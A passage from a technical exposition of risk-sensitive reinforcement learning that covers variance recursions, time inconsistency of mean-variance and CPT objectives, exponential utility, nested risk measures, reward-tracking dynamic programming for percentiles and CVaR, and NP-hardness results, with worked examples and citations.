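$$\sigma^2_k(s) = \gamma^2 \sum_{s'} p(s'|s)\,\sigma^2_{k-1}(s') \;+\; \gamma^2\Big[\sum_{s'} p(s'|s)\,V_{k-1}(s')^2 - \Big(\sum_{s'} p(s'|s)\,V_{k-1}(s')\Big)^2\Big].$$

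The first term is the average variance that remains once the agent knows the next state. The second is the variance of the next state's value. For the workshop with three days left, a machine that survives the first day has value 6 and variance 4, and one that wears out has value 4 and variance 0. The recursion gives ½·4 + ½·0 + 1 = 3, as before.

An equivalent method computes the mean of the squared return, $M_k(s)$, and subtracts the squared mean at the end:

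$$M_k(s) = r(s)^2 + 2\gamma\, r(s) \sum_{s'} p(s'|s)\,V_{k-1}(s') + \gamma^2 \sum_{s'} p(s'|s)\,M_{k-1}(s').$$

Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor (2013), in *Policy Evaluation with Variance Related Risk Criteria in Markov Decision Processes*, build on this form because it is linear in $V$ and $M$ together, so temporal-difference learning can estimate both from samples.

Scoring a fixed policy by its variance is therefore easy, but improving the policy is harder. The standard method, policy iteration, computes the value of every state under the current policy, switches each state to the action that looks best given those values, and repeats. It works for the mean because the ordinary Bellman equation is monotone, meaning that raising the value of a next state never lowers the value of the present one, so improving one state never makes another worse. Sobel's equation lacks this property when we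 compare policies, since changing an action also alters the means in its second term. If one of two possible next states already has the higher value, raising that value further widens the gap and increases the variance one step earlier. Prashanth and Fu give this as the reason policy iteration cannot solve problems with a variance constraint.

The step-by-step solution still works if all the policies under consideration have the same expected return from every state. The second term then no longer depends on how those policies differ later on, so it becomes an ordinary cost for each step, and minimising the variance becomes a standard decision problem with discount factor $\gamma^2$. *Mean-Variance Optimization of Discrete Time Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2017) uses this to develop a policy iteration algorithm that finds the policy with the least variance for a given mean. In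 the workshop, running slowly and running fast both have a mean of 6 with two days left. Choosing the slow option there keeps the three-day average at 9 and cuts the variance from 3 to 1. But the method can only break ties of this kind, so it cannot accept a lower mean in exchange for less variance.

Percentiles and CVaR are hard to evaluate even for a fixed policy, because no known finite set of statistics lets an algorithm compute them exactly by such a recursion. An algorithm can instead carry an approximation of the whole return distribution backwards, which is called distributional reinforcement learning. Marthe and colleagues show that if it stores $N$ evenly spaced quantiles per state, the error in the distribution is at most $H^2\Delta/2N$, where $H$ is the horizon and $\Delta$ is the range of a single reward. For CVaR at risk level $\alpha$, the bound is $1/\alpha$ times as large.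 In their test on a simple chain of coin-flip rewards, the error in CVaR was about a fifth of the bound and, like the bound, grew with the square of the horizon.

### Throwing away reward after good luck

*Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Mannor and Tsitsiklis, 2011) gives an example of how badly choosing one step at a time can go wrong. An agent first receives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability. It then moves to a state where it chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. We score the total reward by its mean minus 4 times its variance.

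| Second choice | Possible returns | Mean | Variance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the 1 | 1 or 2 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Never take the 1 | 0 or 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 |
| Take the 1 only after a 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Take the 1 only after a 1 | 0 or 2 | 1 | 1 | −3 |

In this example, whenever the penalty exceeds 2, the best plan takes the 1 after bad luck and refuses it after good luck. The same defect makes a mean-variance agent refuse a free lottery ticket, but here the agent is offsetting earlier luck. Mannor and Tsitsiklis note that an agent with unexpectedly large early rewards may actively seek losses later to keep the variance small.

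The plan also requires memory. The agent faces the second choice in the same state whatever happened first, so a Markov policy has to treat both cases alike and scores at most 0.5, even if it randomises the second choice. A reward-tracking policy can choose differently in each case and scores 1. Mannor and Tsitsiklis originally stated the example with a cap of zero on the variance and let the agent decline to play for a sure 0. Under that cap, every Markov policy has to decline, while a reward-tracking policy earns a sure 1.

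Suppose the first reward was 1 and the agent plans again from that point with the same objective. The second reward is certain, so taking the 1 scores 1 and refusing it scores 0. Counting the reward already received does not change the choice, because a sure 2 still beats a sure 1. The agent therefore abandons its plan and takes the 1. If it always re-plans like this, its score measured from the start falls to 0.5.

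This is time inconsistency, in which a plan that was best at the start stops being best under the same objective once the agent has carried out part of it. At the start, the agent refused the 1 to make the lucky and unlucky cases alike. Once it knows which case occurred, the difference between them no longer adds to its variance. The gamble in the first table has the same problem, since an agent that reaches the state and applies its 10% risk level again from there will switch to the sure 5.

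### Why CPT can require randomising

Under CPT, even an agent with a single decision may do best by choosing at random. To see why, let the value function be the identity and the probability weighting function be $w^+(p) = \sqrt{p}$. The agent can take a sure 1, which scores 1, or a gamble with a 5% chance of 4, which scores $4\sqrt{0.05}$, or about 0.89. Suppose it instead chooses the gamble with probability $q$. It gets at least 1 with probability $1 - 0.95q$ and it gets 4 with probability $0.05q$, so the score is

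$$\sqrt{1 - 0.95q} + 3\sqrt{0.05q}.$$

At $q = 0.2$ this is 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2, which is better than either pure choice. The best value is about 1.21, at $q \approx 0.34$. Randomising helps because the curve enlarges very small probabilities the most. A 1% chance is weighted at ten times its true probability, but a 5% chance at only about 4.5 times. A small chance of playing the gamble therefore adds more to the score than it takes away.

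Such an agent is also time-inconsistent. If its random draw selects the gamble and it then reconsiders, it will value the gamble at 0.89 and the sure reward at 1, so it will take the sure reward.

Lepel and Barakat (2024), in *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that CPT can require randomising. They use a different weighting curve, under which the two pure choices score 1 and 1.08 and a mixture scores 1.19. They also show that an agent may need memory and randomisation together. In their example, the first step gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the agent then chooses between a sure 1 and an equal chance of 0 or 2. The value function is exponential, so memory would be unnecessary if the probabilities were undistorted. With distorted probabilities, the best Markov policy scores about 0.616, while a policy that always takes the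 sure 1 after a 0 and gambles 40% of the time after a 1 scores about 0.625.

Their positive result limits how much memory an agent can need. In a finite-horizon problem where the state and action determine the reward, a randomised reward-tracking policy can exactly reproduce the return distribution of any policy, even one that uses the whole history. For each state, time step and accumulated reward, the reward-tracking policy gives each action the average probability it had under the original policy across all histories leading there. The next state and accumulated reward depend only on these quantities and the chosen action, so both policies produce the same distribution of states and accumulated rewards at every step. The result holds for every objective that depends only on the return distribution, including variance, percentiles and CVaR.

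When the objective is a variance penalty, a percentile or CVaR, deterministic reward-tracking policies are enough, because a random mixture of two policies never scores higher than the better of the two. If the variance is capped instead, randomising can help, as it did for the two bets in the coupon example.

| Objective | Independence | Translation | Policies that suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | yes | yes | Markov, deterministic |
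| Exponential utility, undiscounted | yes | yes | Markov, deterministic |
| Other expected utilities | yes | usually not | reward-tracking, deterministic |
| Mean − λ × variance | no | yes | reward-tracking, deterministic |
| Percentile or CVaR | no | yes | reward-tracking, deterministic |
| CPT value | no | no | reward-tracking, randomised |

Whether a policy needs extra memory also depends on what the state already contains. Bäuerle and Rieder's *More Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* considers a gambler who bets repeatedly and maximises the expected value of a power of the final capital. The state is the gambler's current capital, so it already includes past winnings. If the power is 1/2 and the gambler has a 60% chance of winning each even-money bet, the best policy is to stake about 38% of current capital in every round, however many remain.

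### Exponential utility

Besides the mean, one family of objectives keeps step-by-step solutions exact. Ronald Howard and James Matheson introduced it into Markov decision processes in 1972. For rewards, it is

$$U_\beta(G) = -\frac{1}{\beta}\,\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\beta G}\big],$$

where a positive $\beta$ makes the agent averse to risk and a negative one makes it seek risk. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the score approaches the mean.

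This works because an exponential turns sums into products. If the agent has already collected $y$ and will collect $G'$, then $e^{-\beta(y+G')} = e^{-\beta y}e^{-\beta G'}$. The past multiplies every option by the same positive number, so it cannot change their order. In an undiscounted problem whose rewards depend only on the state and action, the best score with $k$ steps left satisfies

$$U_k(s) = \max_a\Big[R(s,a) - \frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,e^{-\beta\, U_{k-1}(s')}\Big].$$

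With $\beta = 0.5$ and two days left in the workshop, running slowly scores 6 and running fast scores 5.13, so the tie disappears. With three days left, running slowly scores 8 and running fast scores 8.76. The best policy therefore needs no record of past earnings: run fast, then slowly, then fast whenever the machine is good.

Marthe and colleagues prove that, among continuous objectives, the step-by-step solution works in every undiscounted problem only for those that rank policies in the same way as the mean or an exponential utility. An objective is continuous if a small change in the return distribution causes only a small change in the score. Percentiles are not continuous, so this result does not cover them, but they fail the independence test. Carrying the entire return distribution backwards does not get around the result. A distributional algorithm that picks the action with the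 best CVaR in each state is not guaranteed to find the policy with the best CVaR, though it may still perform well, and Marthe and colleagues acknowledge that such algorithms sometimes achieve a higher average return.

An expansion for small $\beta$ gives the exact link to the mean-variance objective:

$$-\frac{1}{\beta}\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\beta G}\big] = \mathbb{E}[G] - \frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}(G) + O(\beta^2),$$

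so $\beta$ acts like a variance penalty of $\lambda = \beta/2$. (In Prashanth and Ghavamzadeh (2014), in *Variance-Constrained Actor-Critic Algorithms for Discounted and Average Reward MDPs*, the coefficient appears as $1/\beta$, which is a misprint.) The workshop policy above returns 10 or 8 with equal probability, so it has mean 9 and variance 1. At $\beta = 0.5$, the approximation gives 8.75, close to the exact 8.76.

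At $\beta = 4$, however, the approximation gives 7, while the exact score is 8.17. A mean-variance agent with the corresponding penalty of 2 would therefore prefer a steady 8 to a return of either 8 or 10. An exponential-utility agent never makes that mistake, because its score cannot fall when every outcome stays the same or improves. In the two-step example, it always takes the second 1.

The main practical objection is that $\beta$ is hard to choose. Tamar and colleagues think people understand variance better than an exponent, and Prashanth and Ghavamzadeh find it more natural to set a limit on the variance than an exact trade-off. Large values of $\beta$ also make the score hard to estimate from samples, since a few very bad episodes can dominate the average of $e^{-\beta G}$.

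Discounting also complicates the method. A reward at step $t$ enters the return multiplied by $\gamma^{t-1}$, so the agent's remaining decisions follow an exponential utility with parameter $\beta\gamma^{t-1}$. Kun-Jen Chung and Sobel showed in 1987 that dynamic programming still works if the parameter changes this way at each step, but the best policy then depends on time even over an infinite horizon. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent's risk aversion drops to about a tenth of its initial level after 22 steps, and the agent later becomes almost risk-neutral. Bäuerle, Pitera and Stettner (2026), in *Policy stability and ultimate stationarity in discounted risk-sensitive stochastic control*, study when the best policy eventually stops changing.

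An agent can also learn for exponential utility without knowing the model. Vivek Borkar published a version of Q-learning for it in 2002, and the guarantees for such methods long concerned only what happens in the limit of unlimited data. Mirza, Murthy and colleagues (2026), in *Finite Time Analysis of Risk-Sensitive RL via Noisy Power Iteration*, give the first finite-time guarantees for learning without a model when the process never ends and the score is a long-run average. For rewards, their Bellman equation becomes

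$$\rho\, Q(s,a) = e^{-\beta R(s,a)} \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,\min_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

Here $Q$ measures how bad a state-action pair is, so the agent picks the action with the smallest $Q$. The unknown $\rho$ is the factor by which $\mathbb{E}[e^{-\beta G}]$ changes per step in the long run, and the score is $-\frac{1}{\beta}\log\rho$. The algorithm repeatedly applies a sampled version of the right-hand side and rescales the result to stop it from growing or shrinking without limit.

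Mirza and colleagues prove that about $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples from one continuous run are enough for an error of $\varepsilon$, ignoring logarithmic factors and constants that depend on the problem. Halving the error therefore takes roughly four times as much data. The proof assumes that under every fixed policy the process can get from any state to any other and does not cycle with a fixed period.

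The same score has a second interpretation that may help in choosing $\beta$. It equals the worst average reward an adversary could cause by altering the transition probabilities, with a penalty of $1/\beta$ added for each unit of change (measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to quantify the difference between two distributions). A larger $\beta$ lowers the penalty, so the resulting policy is more robust to errors in the model.

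### Three responses to time inconsistency

A designer who wants another objective has to decide what the agent should do when its original plan stops looking best. Robert Strotz described two options in 1955. The agent can commit to the plan it made at the start, or it can choose a plan it will have no reason to abandon. The designer can also change the objective so that the conflict does not arise.

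**Commitment** by definition gives the best score on the original objective, which is 1 in the two-step example. But the best plan is hard to compute (NP-hard for mean-variance objectives), and it may require behaviour that looks absurd when the time comes, such as refusing free reward.

**Equilibrium planning** treats the agent at each time step as a separate player in a game. Each player picks the action with the best score from its own point of view, knowing what the later players will do. The result is an equilibrium if no player would gain by deviating alone. In the two-step example, the last player always takes the 1, so the score is 0.5.

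The loss can be larger if the variance penalty is raised to 8 and the agent can decline to play for a sure 0, as in the original version. The first player knows that its successor will always take the 1, so playing is worth 1.5 − 8·0.25 = −0.5. It therefore declines and earns 0, although an agent able to commit would earn a sure 1.

Lesmana and Pun (2021), in *A Subgame Perfect Equilibrium Reinforcement Learning Approach to Time-inconsistent Problems*, nevertheless argue for equilibrium plans. They reason that the environment may change unexpectedly over a long horizon, so an agent acting for a person should keep its plan open to revision. They also point out that there is no general and efficient way to find the best committed plan. Their method, backward policy iteration, starts at the last time step and improves each action while holding the later ones fixed. It also tracks how the same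 future is valued from different starting times, which the ordinary value function does not record. They prove that the method stops at an equilibrium.

The computational argument is strong, but the argument about surprises is less convincing. A reward-tracking policy already responds to anything the model allows for. If the model turns out to be wrong, the agent can correct it and recompute the plan that would have been best from the start, without reapplying its risk objective from the present. Equilibrium planning makes most sense when nobody can enforce the commitment, for instance when a person can override the agent halfway through and will judge its prospects from there.

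Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023), in *Time-Consistency in the Mean-Variance Problem*, calculate the cost for an investor who divides money between a bond and a risky asset and cares about the mean and variance of final wealth. In their example, each period the risky asset either gains four times the bond's interest rate or loses an amount equal to that rate, with equal probability. Their formulas give the following improvements over holding only the bond, measured as twice the mean minus the variance:

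| Periods | Committed plan | Equilibrium plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| 50 | 6.11 | 2.00 |

The amount the equilibrium investor puts into the risky asset does not depend on current wealth. The committed investor invests in proportion to the gap between its wealth and a target, so it takes more risk after losses and less after gains. In a market with larger jumps, a lucky period could take its wealth past the target. The formula would then have it bet against an asset with a favourable expected return, which is analogous to refusing the free 1.

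Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz also show that the committed plan satisfies a Bellman equation if the state is the probability distribution of wealth instead of the investor's actual wealth. In that sense, the inconsistency results from leaving information out of the state. Using the distribution as the state helps compute the plan, but an investor who looks at their actual wealth and optimises again will still want to deviate.

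**Nested objectives** remove the conflict by applying the risk measure at every step to the reward plus the value of what follows:

$$V_k(s) = \max_a\; \mathcal{S}\big(r + \gamma V_{k-1}(s')\big),$$

where $\mathcal{S}$ could be CVaR, for example. Because the objective is defined by its own Bellman equation, dynamic programming solves it, and a suitable Markov policy stays best throughout. Bäuerle and Rieder credit Andrzej Ruszczyński with establishing such methods for a broad class of risk measures in 2010, including value iteration and, over an infinite horizon, policy improvement. Some methods for CPT use a similar step-by-step score.

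The drawback is that the nested score no longer describes the distribution of the total return. Suppose an agent earns 0 or 1 on each of two fair coin tosses. The total is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities one quarter, one half and one quarter. Static CVaR at risk level 50% averages the worst half of these outcomes, which gives 0.5. Nested CVaR first scores the second toss alone, and its worst half is 0. It then adds this 0 to each outcome of the first toss and again averages the worst half, which gives a nested score of 0. Taking the worst half twice leaves only the worst quarter of the outcomes.

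The difference grows with the horizon. For 100 coins, the static score is about 46, while the nested score is still 0. The designer could use a milder risk level at each step, but the right level depends on the problem. To match the static score at 50%, the nested score needs a level of about 67% for two coins and about 93% for 100. Exponential utility is again the exception because, without discounting, applying it at every step gives the same score as applying it once to the total.

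## Solving a known model exactly by recording past reward

Dynamic programming can still find the plan that is best as judged from the start if the state includes the reward collected so far. According to the survey *Risk-averse autonomous systems* (2021), the idea goes back at least to a 1977 paper on expected utility, which called the enlarged state a "summary space". The method requires known transition probabilities, and its main drawback is the size of the new state space.

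### Why the reward so far is enough

As Lepel and Barakat prove for rewards that the state and action determine, a reward-tracking policy can match the return distribution of any other policy by copying its average behaviour. Mannor and Tsitsiklis also allow random rewards, and they use the result to describe every policy at once. Let $z_t(s,w,a)$ be the probability that at step $t$ the agent is in state $s$, has collected an undiscounted reward of $w$ and takes action $a$. These numbers must satisfy

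$$\sum_{a'} z_{t+1}(s',w',a') = \sum_{s,w,a} z_t(s,w,a)\,p(s',\,w'-w\,|\,s,a),$$

where $p(s',r|s,a)$ is the probability of moving to $s'$ with reward $r$. The equation is linear, so the return distributions that some policy can achieve form a polytope, the many-dimensional version of a polygon. Deterministic policies can reach every corner of it.

Solving a risk-sensitive problem means finding the best point of this polytope. This is easy for an expected utility, which is linear in the distribution. Replace the rewards with a single final reward of $u(w)$, and ordinary dynamic programming on the pairs $(s,w)$ finds the best policy. Objectives other than expected utility need an extra step.

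The number of pairs depends on the rewards. If they are whole numbers between $-K$ and $K$, there are at most $2KH+1$ possible totals, so the enlarged problem has at most $2KH+1$ times as many states. Twenty workshop machines run for three days have about a million joint conditions and 121 possible totals, which makes about 127 million pairs. Without whole-number rewards, the number of totals can grow exponentially with the horizon. Discounting has this effect even when every reward is 0 or 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$, twenty steps allow over a million different totals. The collected reward is then best treated as a continuous quantity. In *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026), for example, costs lie between 0 and 1 and the extra variable ranges over $[0, t]$ at stage $t$. A computer has to round such a variable to a grid, which introduces an error.

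### Reaching a target

The simplest case is an agent that wants a return of at least $b$ with the highest possible probability. Instead of the reward so far, it can record the remaining target $x = b - w$, which carries the same information. Let $P_k(s,x)$ be the best probability of earning at least $x$ more in the last $k$ steps. Then

$$P_k(s,x) = \max_a \sum_{s',r} p(s',r|s,a)\,P_{k-1}(s',\,x-r),$$

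with $P_0(s,x) = 1$ if $x \le 0$ and 0 otherwise. This is an ordinary expected-reward problem that pays 1 for success.

In the three-day workshop, the operator can reach a total of 8 with certainty, 10 with probability one half and 12 with probability one quarter. The best action depends on past earnings. Suppose the machine is good on the second morning and the target is 10. An operator who earned 4 on the first day needs 6 more and can guarantee it by running the machine slowly on the second day and fast on the third. One who earned 2 needs 8 more and has to run it fast on both remaining days, which works half the time.

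The same results give the best percentile at every risk level $\alpha$, which is the highest target the agent can reach with probability at least $1-\alpha$. For the workshop, this is 8 at risk levels below 50%, 10 from 50% up to 75%, and 12 at 75% and above. *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion* (2025) uses an enlarged problem of this kind, in which the final value is 1 or 0 depending on the sign of the remaining target.

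If an agent is trained only to reach a target, every action scores the same once the target is secured or out of reach. An operator who needs 9 more in two days cannot reach the target, so leaving the machine idle scores as well as running it. Breaking ties in favour of the higher mean avoids this waste. To maximise the mean under a chance constraint, a designer can solve a linear program in the variables $z_t(s,w,a)$, since the mean and the probability of missing the target are both linear in them. The resulting policy may have to randomise.

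### Turning the variance into a search over one number

The variance is harder because it contains the square of the mean, which depends on the whole policy. But for any number $y$,

$$\mathbb{E}[(G-y)^2] = \mathrm{Var}(G) + (\mathbb{E}[G]-y)^2,$$

so the variance is the smallest value of the left-hand side, reached when $y$ equals the mean. Substituting this into the mean-variance objective gives

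$$\max_\pi\big\{\mathbb{E}[G]-\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(G)\big\} = \max_y\,\max_\pi\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,G-\lambda(G-y)^2\,\big].$$

For a fixed $y$, the inner problem is an expected-utility problem that dynamic programming can solve on the enlarged state. Xia and Yu (2025), in *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, call $y$ the pseudo mean and record $y$ minus the reward so far.

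In the earlier two-step problem, a coin toss pays 0 or 1 and the agent then takes or refuses another 1. With $\lambda = 4$, taking the extra 1 changes the inner score of an agent that has collected $w$ by $8(y-w)-3$, so the agent should take it when $y$ exceeds $w + 0.375$.

| Pseudo mean $y$ | Best plan for that $y$ | Inner score | Highest inner score in the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.375 | Never take the 1 | −0.5 − 4(y − 0.5)² | below −0.56 |
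| 0.375 to 1.375 | Take it only after a 0 | 1 − 4(y − 1)² | 1, at y = 1 |
| Above 1.375 | Always take it | 0.5 − 4(y − 1.5)² | 0.5, at y = 1.5 |

The best choice is $y = 1$, and its plan makes the return exactly 1. The inner score has a second peak at 1.5, where a local search can get stuck.

Xia and Yu's algorithm alternates between the two maximisations. It sets $y$ to the mean of the current policy, solves the inner problem, and repeats until nothing changes. If it starts from "never take the 1", it sets $y = 0.5$, finds the plan that takes the 1 only after a 0, and reaches the optimum. But if it starts from "always take it", it sets $y = 1.5$ and stays there with a score of 0.5. Xia and Yu prove that the algorithm stops at a local optimum after finitely many rounds, and that this optimum is global under an extra condition. Multi-period portfolio selection satisfies this condition, and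 there the algorithm reproduces Li and Ng's 2000 formula. In Xia and Yu's numerical tests, it always found the global optimum for portfolios and for a queue, but only local optima for an inventory problem.

### Searching for the global optimum

*Global Algorithms for Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Xia and Ma, 2023) gives a search that cannot get stuck in this way. It addresses the per-step variance of a process that never ends. This problem needs no enlarged state because the penalty $\lambda(r_t-y)^2$ is part of each step's reward.

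A policy with mean $\mu$ has an inner score equal to its true score minus $\lambda(y-\mu)^2$. Suppose a policy has the highest inner score at $y$. Any other policy whose mean is at least as close to $y$ has no larger deduction and no higher inner score, so its true score cannot be higher either. The search can therefore discard every other policy whose mean is no further from $y$ than this policy's. It then tries a new $y$ from the part of the range it has not yet covered, and keeps the policy with the highest true score so far.

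The same algebra works for the variance of the return, as long as the inner problem uses the enlarged state. In the two-step problem, means lie between 0 and 2. At $y = 0.5$, the optimal plan for the inner problem has mean 1, which rules out means from 0 to 1. The same plan is optimal at $y = 1.25$, which rules out means from 1 to 1.5. At $y = 1.75$, the optimal plan always takes the 1 and has mean 1.5, which rules out means from 1.5 to 2. Solving these three inner problems is enough to prove that 1 is the best score.

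Xia and Ma prove that the search needs at most $2|D|+1$ inner problems, where $|D|$ is the number of deterministic policies. This bound is weak because $|D|$ grows exponentially with the number of states. In their tests, the search needed far fewer. On an inventory problem with 120 policies, it finished after six inner problems with a score of −4.50. An earlier local method could instead stop at −5.38 or −6.38, and the gap between the methods was large when the inventory capacity was large.

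Searching a uniform grid of $y$ values also guarantees a policy close to the global optimum. If the values are $\delta$ apart, one of them lies within $\delta/2$ of the optimal policy's mean, and at that value the optimal policy's inner score is at most $\lambda\delta^2/4$ below its true score. The policy with the highest inner score there does at least as well, and its true score is never below its inner score. The best policy found is therefore within $\lambda\delta^2/4$ of the optimum. With $\lambda = 4$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the loss is at most 0.01. Xia and Yu call it intractable to try every possible $y$, which is true for a continuous range, but a grid is enough for an approximate answer. The number of grid points grows with the range of possible returns.

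### Searching over a threshold for CVaR

Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott applied the same two-level idea to CVaR in 2011. They started from Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, which for rewards gives

$$\max_\pi \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G) = \max_\nu\Big\{\nu - \tfrac1\alpha\,\min_\pi\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\nu-G,0)\big]\Big\}.$$

For a fixed threshold $\nu$, the agent minimises its average shortfall. With $x$ as the part of the threshold still to be earned, the least average shortfall satisfies

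$$D_k(s,x) = \min_a \sum_{s',r} p(s',r|s,a)\,D_{k-1}(s',\,x-r), \qquad D_0(s,x)=\max(x,0).$$

This corrects the earlier example, in which dynamic programming wrongly chose a sure 5 over an 88% chance of 20. With a threshold of 20, the sure 5 leaves a shortfall of 15, while the gamble leaves an average shortfall of 0.12 × 20 = 2.4, so the agent now chooses the gamble.

The objective in the outer search again has more than one peak. At $\nu = 5$ the best plan takes the sure 5, and the formula gives 5. The value then drops to about 2.3 near $\nu = 5.7$, where the gamble becomes the better plan, and climbs to 8 at $\nu = 20$. A search that started low and only moved uphill would stop at $\nu = 5$ and choose the wrong plan. Since the recursion computes the shortfall for all thresholds, the designer can check them all for every risk level without solving the problem again.

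With discounting, a reward of $r$ changes the remaining threshold from $x$ to $(x-r)/\gamma$, and the recursion multiplies the later shortfall by $\gamma$. Over an infinite horizon, there is no last step at which to count the shortfall, so every reward in the recursion is zero, and value iteration that starts from a table of zeros stays there. Bäuerle and Ott's guarantee holds only for starting functions of a special unbounded form, which is hard to maintain when a learning algorithm or a neural network estimates the values. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) sets out to remove this difficulty.

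Muni and colleagues pay the agent at each step for reducing its shortfall. In terms of the remaining threshold, the new reward is

$$\tilde r = \max(x,0)-\max(x-r,\,0).$$

An undiscounted agent with a threshold of 20 that earns a reward of 8 three times is credited with 8, 8 and then 4, because it was only 4 short of the threshold before the last reward. When these credits are added up, the intermediate shortfalls cancel and leave the initial threshold minus the final shortfall, so the best policy is unchanged. The intermediate shortfalls also cancel with discounting.

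The new values cannot exceed $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ in absolute value, where $r_{\max}$ bounds the absolute value of a single reward. Starting from any bounded table, each sweep of value iteration multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. Thresholds outside $[-r_{\max}/(1-\gamma),\, r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)]$ can be moved to the nearest endpoint without changing the values, so a finite grid is enough.

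For a grid with spacing $\Delta$, Muni and colleagues prove that rounding in one direction gives a lower bound on the best CVaR and rounding in the other gives an upper bound. (Their proof takes all rewards to be non-positive, which a designer can arrange by subtracting a constant.) The policy from the lower bound has a CVaR within

$$\frac{\gamma\,\Delta}{(1-\gamma)\,\alpha}$$

of the optimum. The factor $1/\alpha$ makes small risk levels expensive. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 0, the risk level is 5%, and the designer wants an error of at most 5% of the range of possible returns. The bound then calls for about 15,000 thresholds per state at $\gamma = 0.95$ and about 79,000 at $\gamma = 0.99$.

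Their experiments used far fewer thresholds. With 5,000, a single computation covered risk levels from 1% to 100%. A simulated robot crossed a grid of terrain, losing 1 unit of reward per step and 10 for entering a crater, and sometimes slipped in an unintended direction. At low risk levels, the resulting policies had a better CVaR than the risk-neutral policy and entered fewer craters, partly by taking a longer route. The upper and lower bounds converged as the spacing between thresholds shrank.

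Muni and colleagues also tested a version of Q-learning that does not need the transition probabilities. Each observed reward determines how every threshold would have changed, so the algorithm uses each transition to update the values for all thresholds. Its policies closely matched those from value iteration, except at risk levels between 50% and 60%, where the preferred route changes. All the tests stored values in tables, so they do not show how well the method works with neural networks.

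### Cumulative prospect theory when reward comes at the end

Brihaye and colleagues solve CPT for problems in which the only reward depends on which final state the agent reaches first. The agent collects nothing before the end, so tracking past reward adds no information. Tracking the time step is also unnecessary. After replacing possible endless loops with an explicit option to stop with nothing, one can compute the average number of times a policy takes each action in each state. A memoryless policy that chooses actions in the same proportions reaches each final state with the same probability as the original policy. Memoryless policies are therefore enough, but they may have to randomise.

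The algorithm first finds every combination of outcome probabilities that some policy can achieve. This is a multi-objective reachability problem, because raising the chance of one final state usually lowers the chance of another. The achievable combinations again form a polytope, which the algorithm searches for the point with the highest CPT value.

For the coupon example, the polytope is a line segment with the safe bet at one end and the risky bet at the other, and the best point lies between them. Always taking the safe bet scores 11.07, but taking the risky bet 4% of the time scores 11.50, because the weighting curve greatly enlarges the resulting 2% chance of winning 50.

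The CPT objective can have several local peaks, so the algorithm divides the space of probabilities into small cubes and tests one achievable point in each. The number of cubes grows exponentially with the number of possible outcomes. This is manageable for a bet with four outcomes but not for many problems in which reward accumulates.

Brihaye and colleagues say their techniques do not apply to costs that accumulate until the agent reaches a target. But if the horizon is fixed, the designer can add the time step and the reward collected so far to the state, and treat each possible total as a separate outcome. A memoryless policy in the enlarged problem is then a policy that tracks past reward in the original. The workshop has at most 7 possible totals over three days but up to 61 over thirty, and the number of totals appears in the exponent.

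### How hard the problems are

Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove that mean-variance optimisation is NP-hard by encoding in it the known hard problem of determining whether positive whole numbers $r_1, \dots, r_n$ can be split into two groups with equal sums. In their construction, the agent stops immediately with a return of 0 in half of all episodes. In the other half, it passes through $n$ states and chooses a reward of either $+r_i$ or $-r_i$ in the $i$-th state.

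Half of the episodes return 0, so the variance is zero only if the rest do too. The chosen rewards must then sum to zero, so the numbers taken with a plus and those taken with a minus have equal sums. Conversely, any equal split gives a policy with zero variance. A fast way to decide whether such a policy exists would therefore solve the puzzle.

For the numbers 1, 2 and 3, the agent can choose +1, +2 and −3, and the variance is zero. For 1, 2 and 4, every possible total is odd, so the variance can't be zero. The smallest possible variance is one quarter, from a total of 1 or −1. The same construction works for a variance penalty. With $\lambda = 4$, the score for a total of $X$ is $X/2 - X^2$, which is zero for $X = 0$ and negative for every other integer. The best score is therefore zero exactly when an equal split exists.

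Trying every combination of signs is easy for three numbers, but sixty numbers have about $10^{18}$ combinations. If the numbers are small, many combinations lead to the same total. Sixty numbers of at most 100 give no more than 12,001 totals, which a table of collected rewards can handle. Such a method is called pseudopolynomial because its running time is polynomial in the values of the numbers, and so exponential in how many digits they have.

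For whole-number rewards, Mannor and Tsitsiklis give a pseudopolynomial method that decides exactly whether some policy has a given mean and a variance below a given cap. The method uses a linear program, because once the mean is fixed, a cap on the variance is a cap on $\mathbb{E}[G^2]$. The problem is harder if the mean only has to exceed some level, because the achievable pairs of mean and variance need not form a convex set. For this case, their algorithm divides the possible means into narrow intervals and minimises $\mathbb{E}[G^2]$ in each. The answer is approximate in mean and variance, and the running time is polynomial in the size of the enlarged problem and in the inverse of the tolerances. For other rewards, rounding down to multiples of $\delta$ changes the mean and $\mathbb{E}[G^2]$ by at most $2KH^2\delta$. They left open whether a pseudopolynomial algorithm can find the smallest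 variance exactly.

Allowing only Markov policies, in order to avoid the large table, makes the problem harder. Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove that it becomes strongly NP-hard, meaning that it stays NP-hard even when all the numbers are small. Their proof encodes 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies every clause in a list. Each clause joins three conditions with "or", such as "$x_2$ is true or $x_4$ is false or $x_5$ is true".

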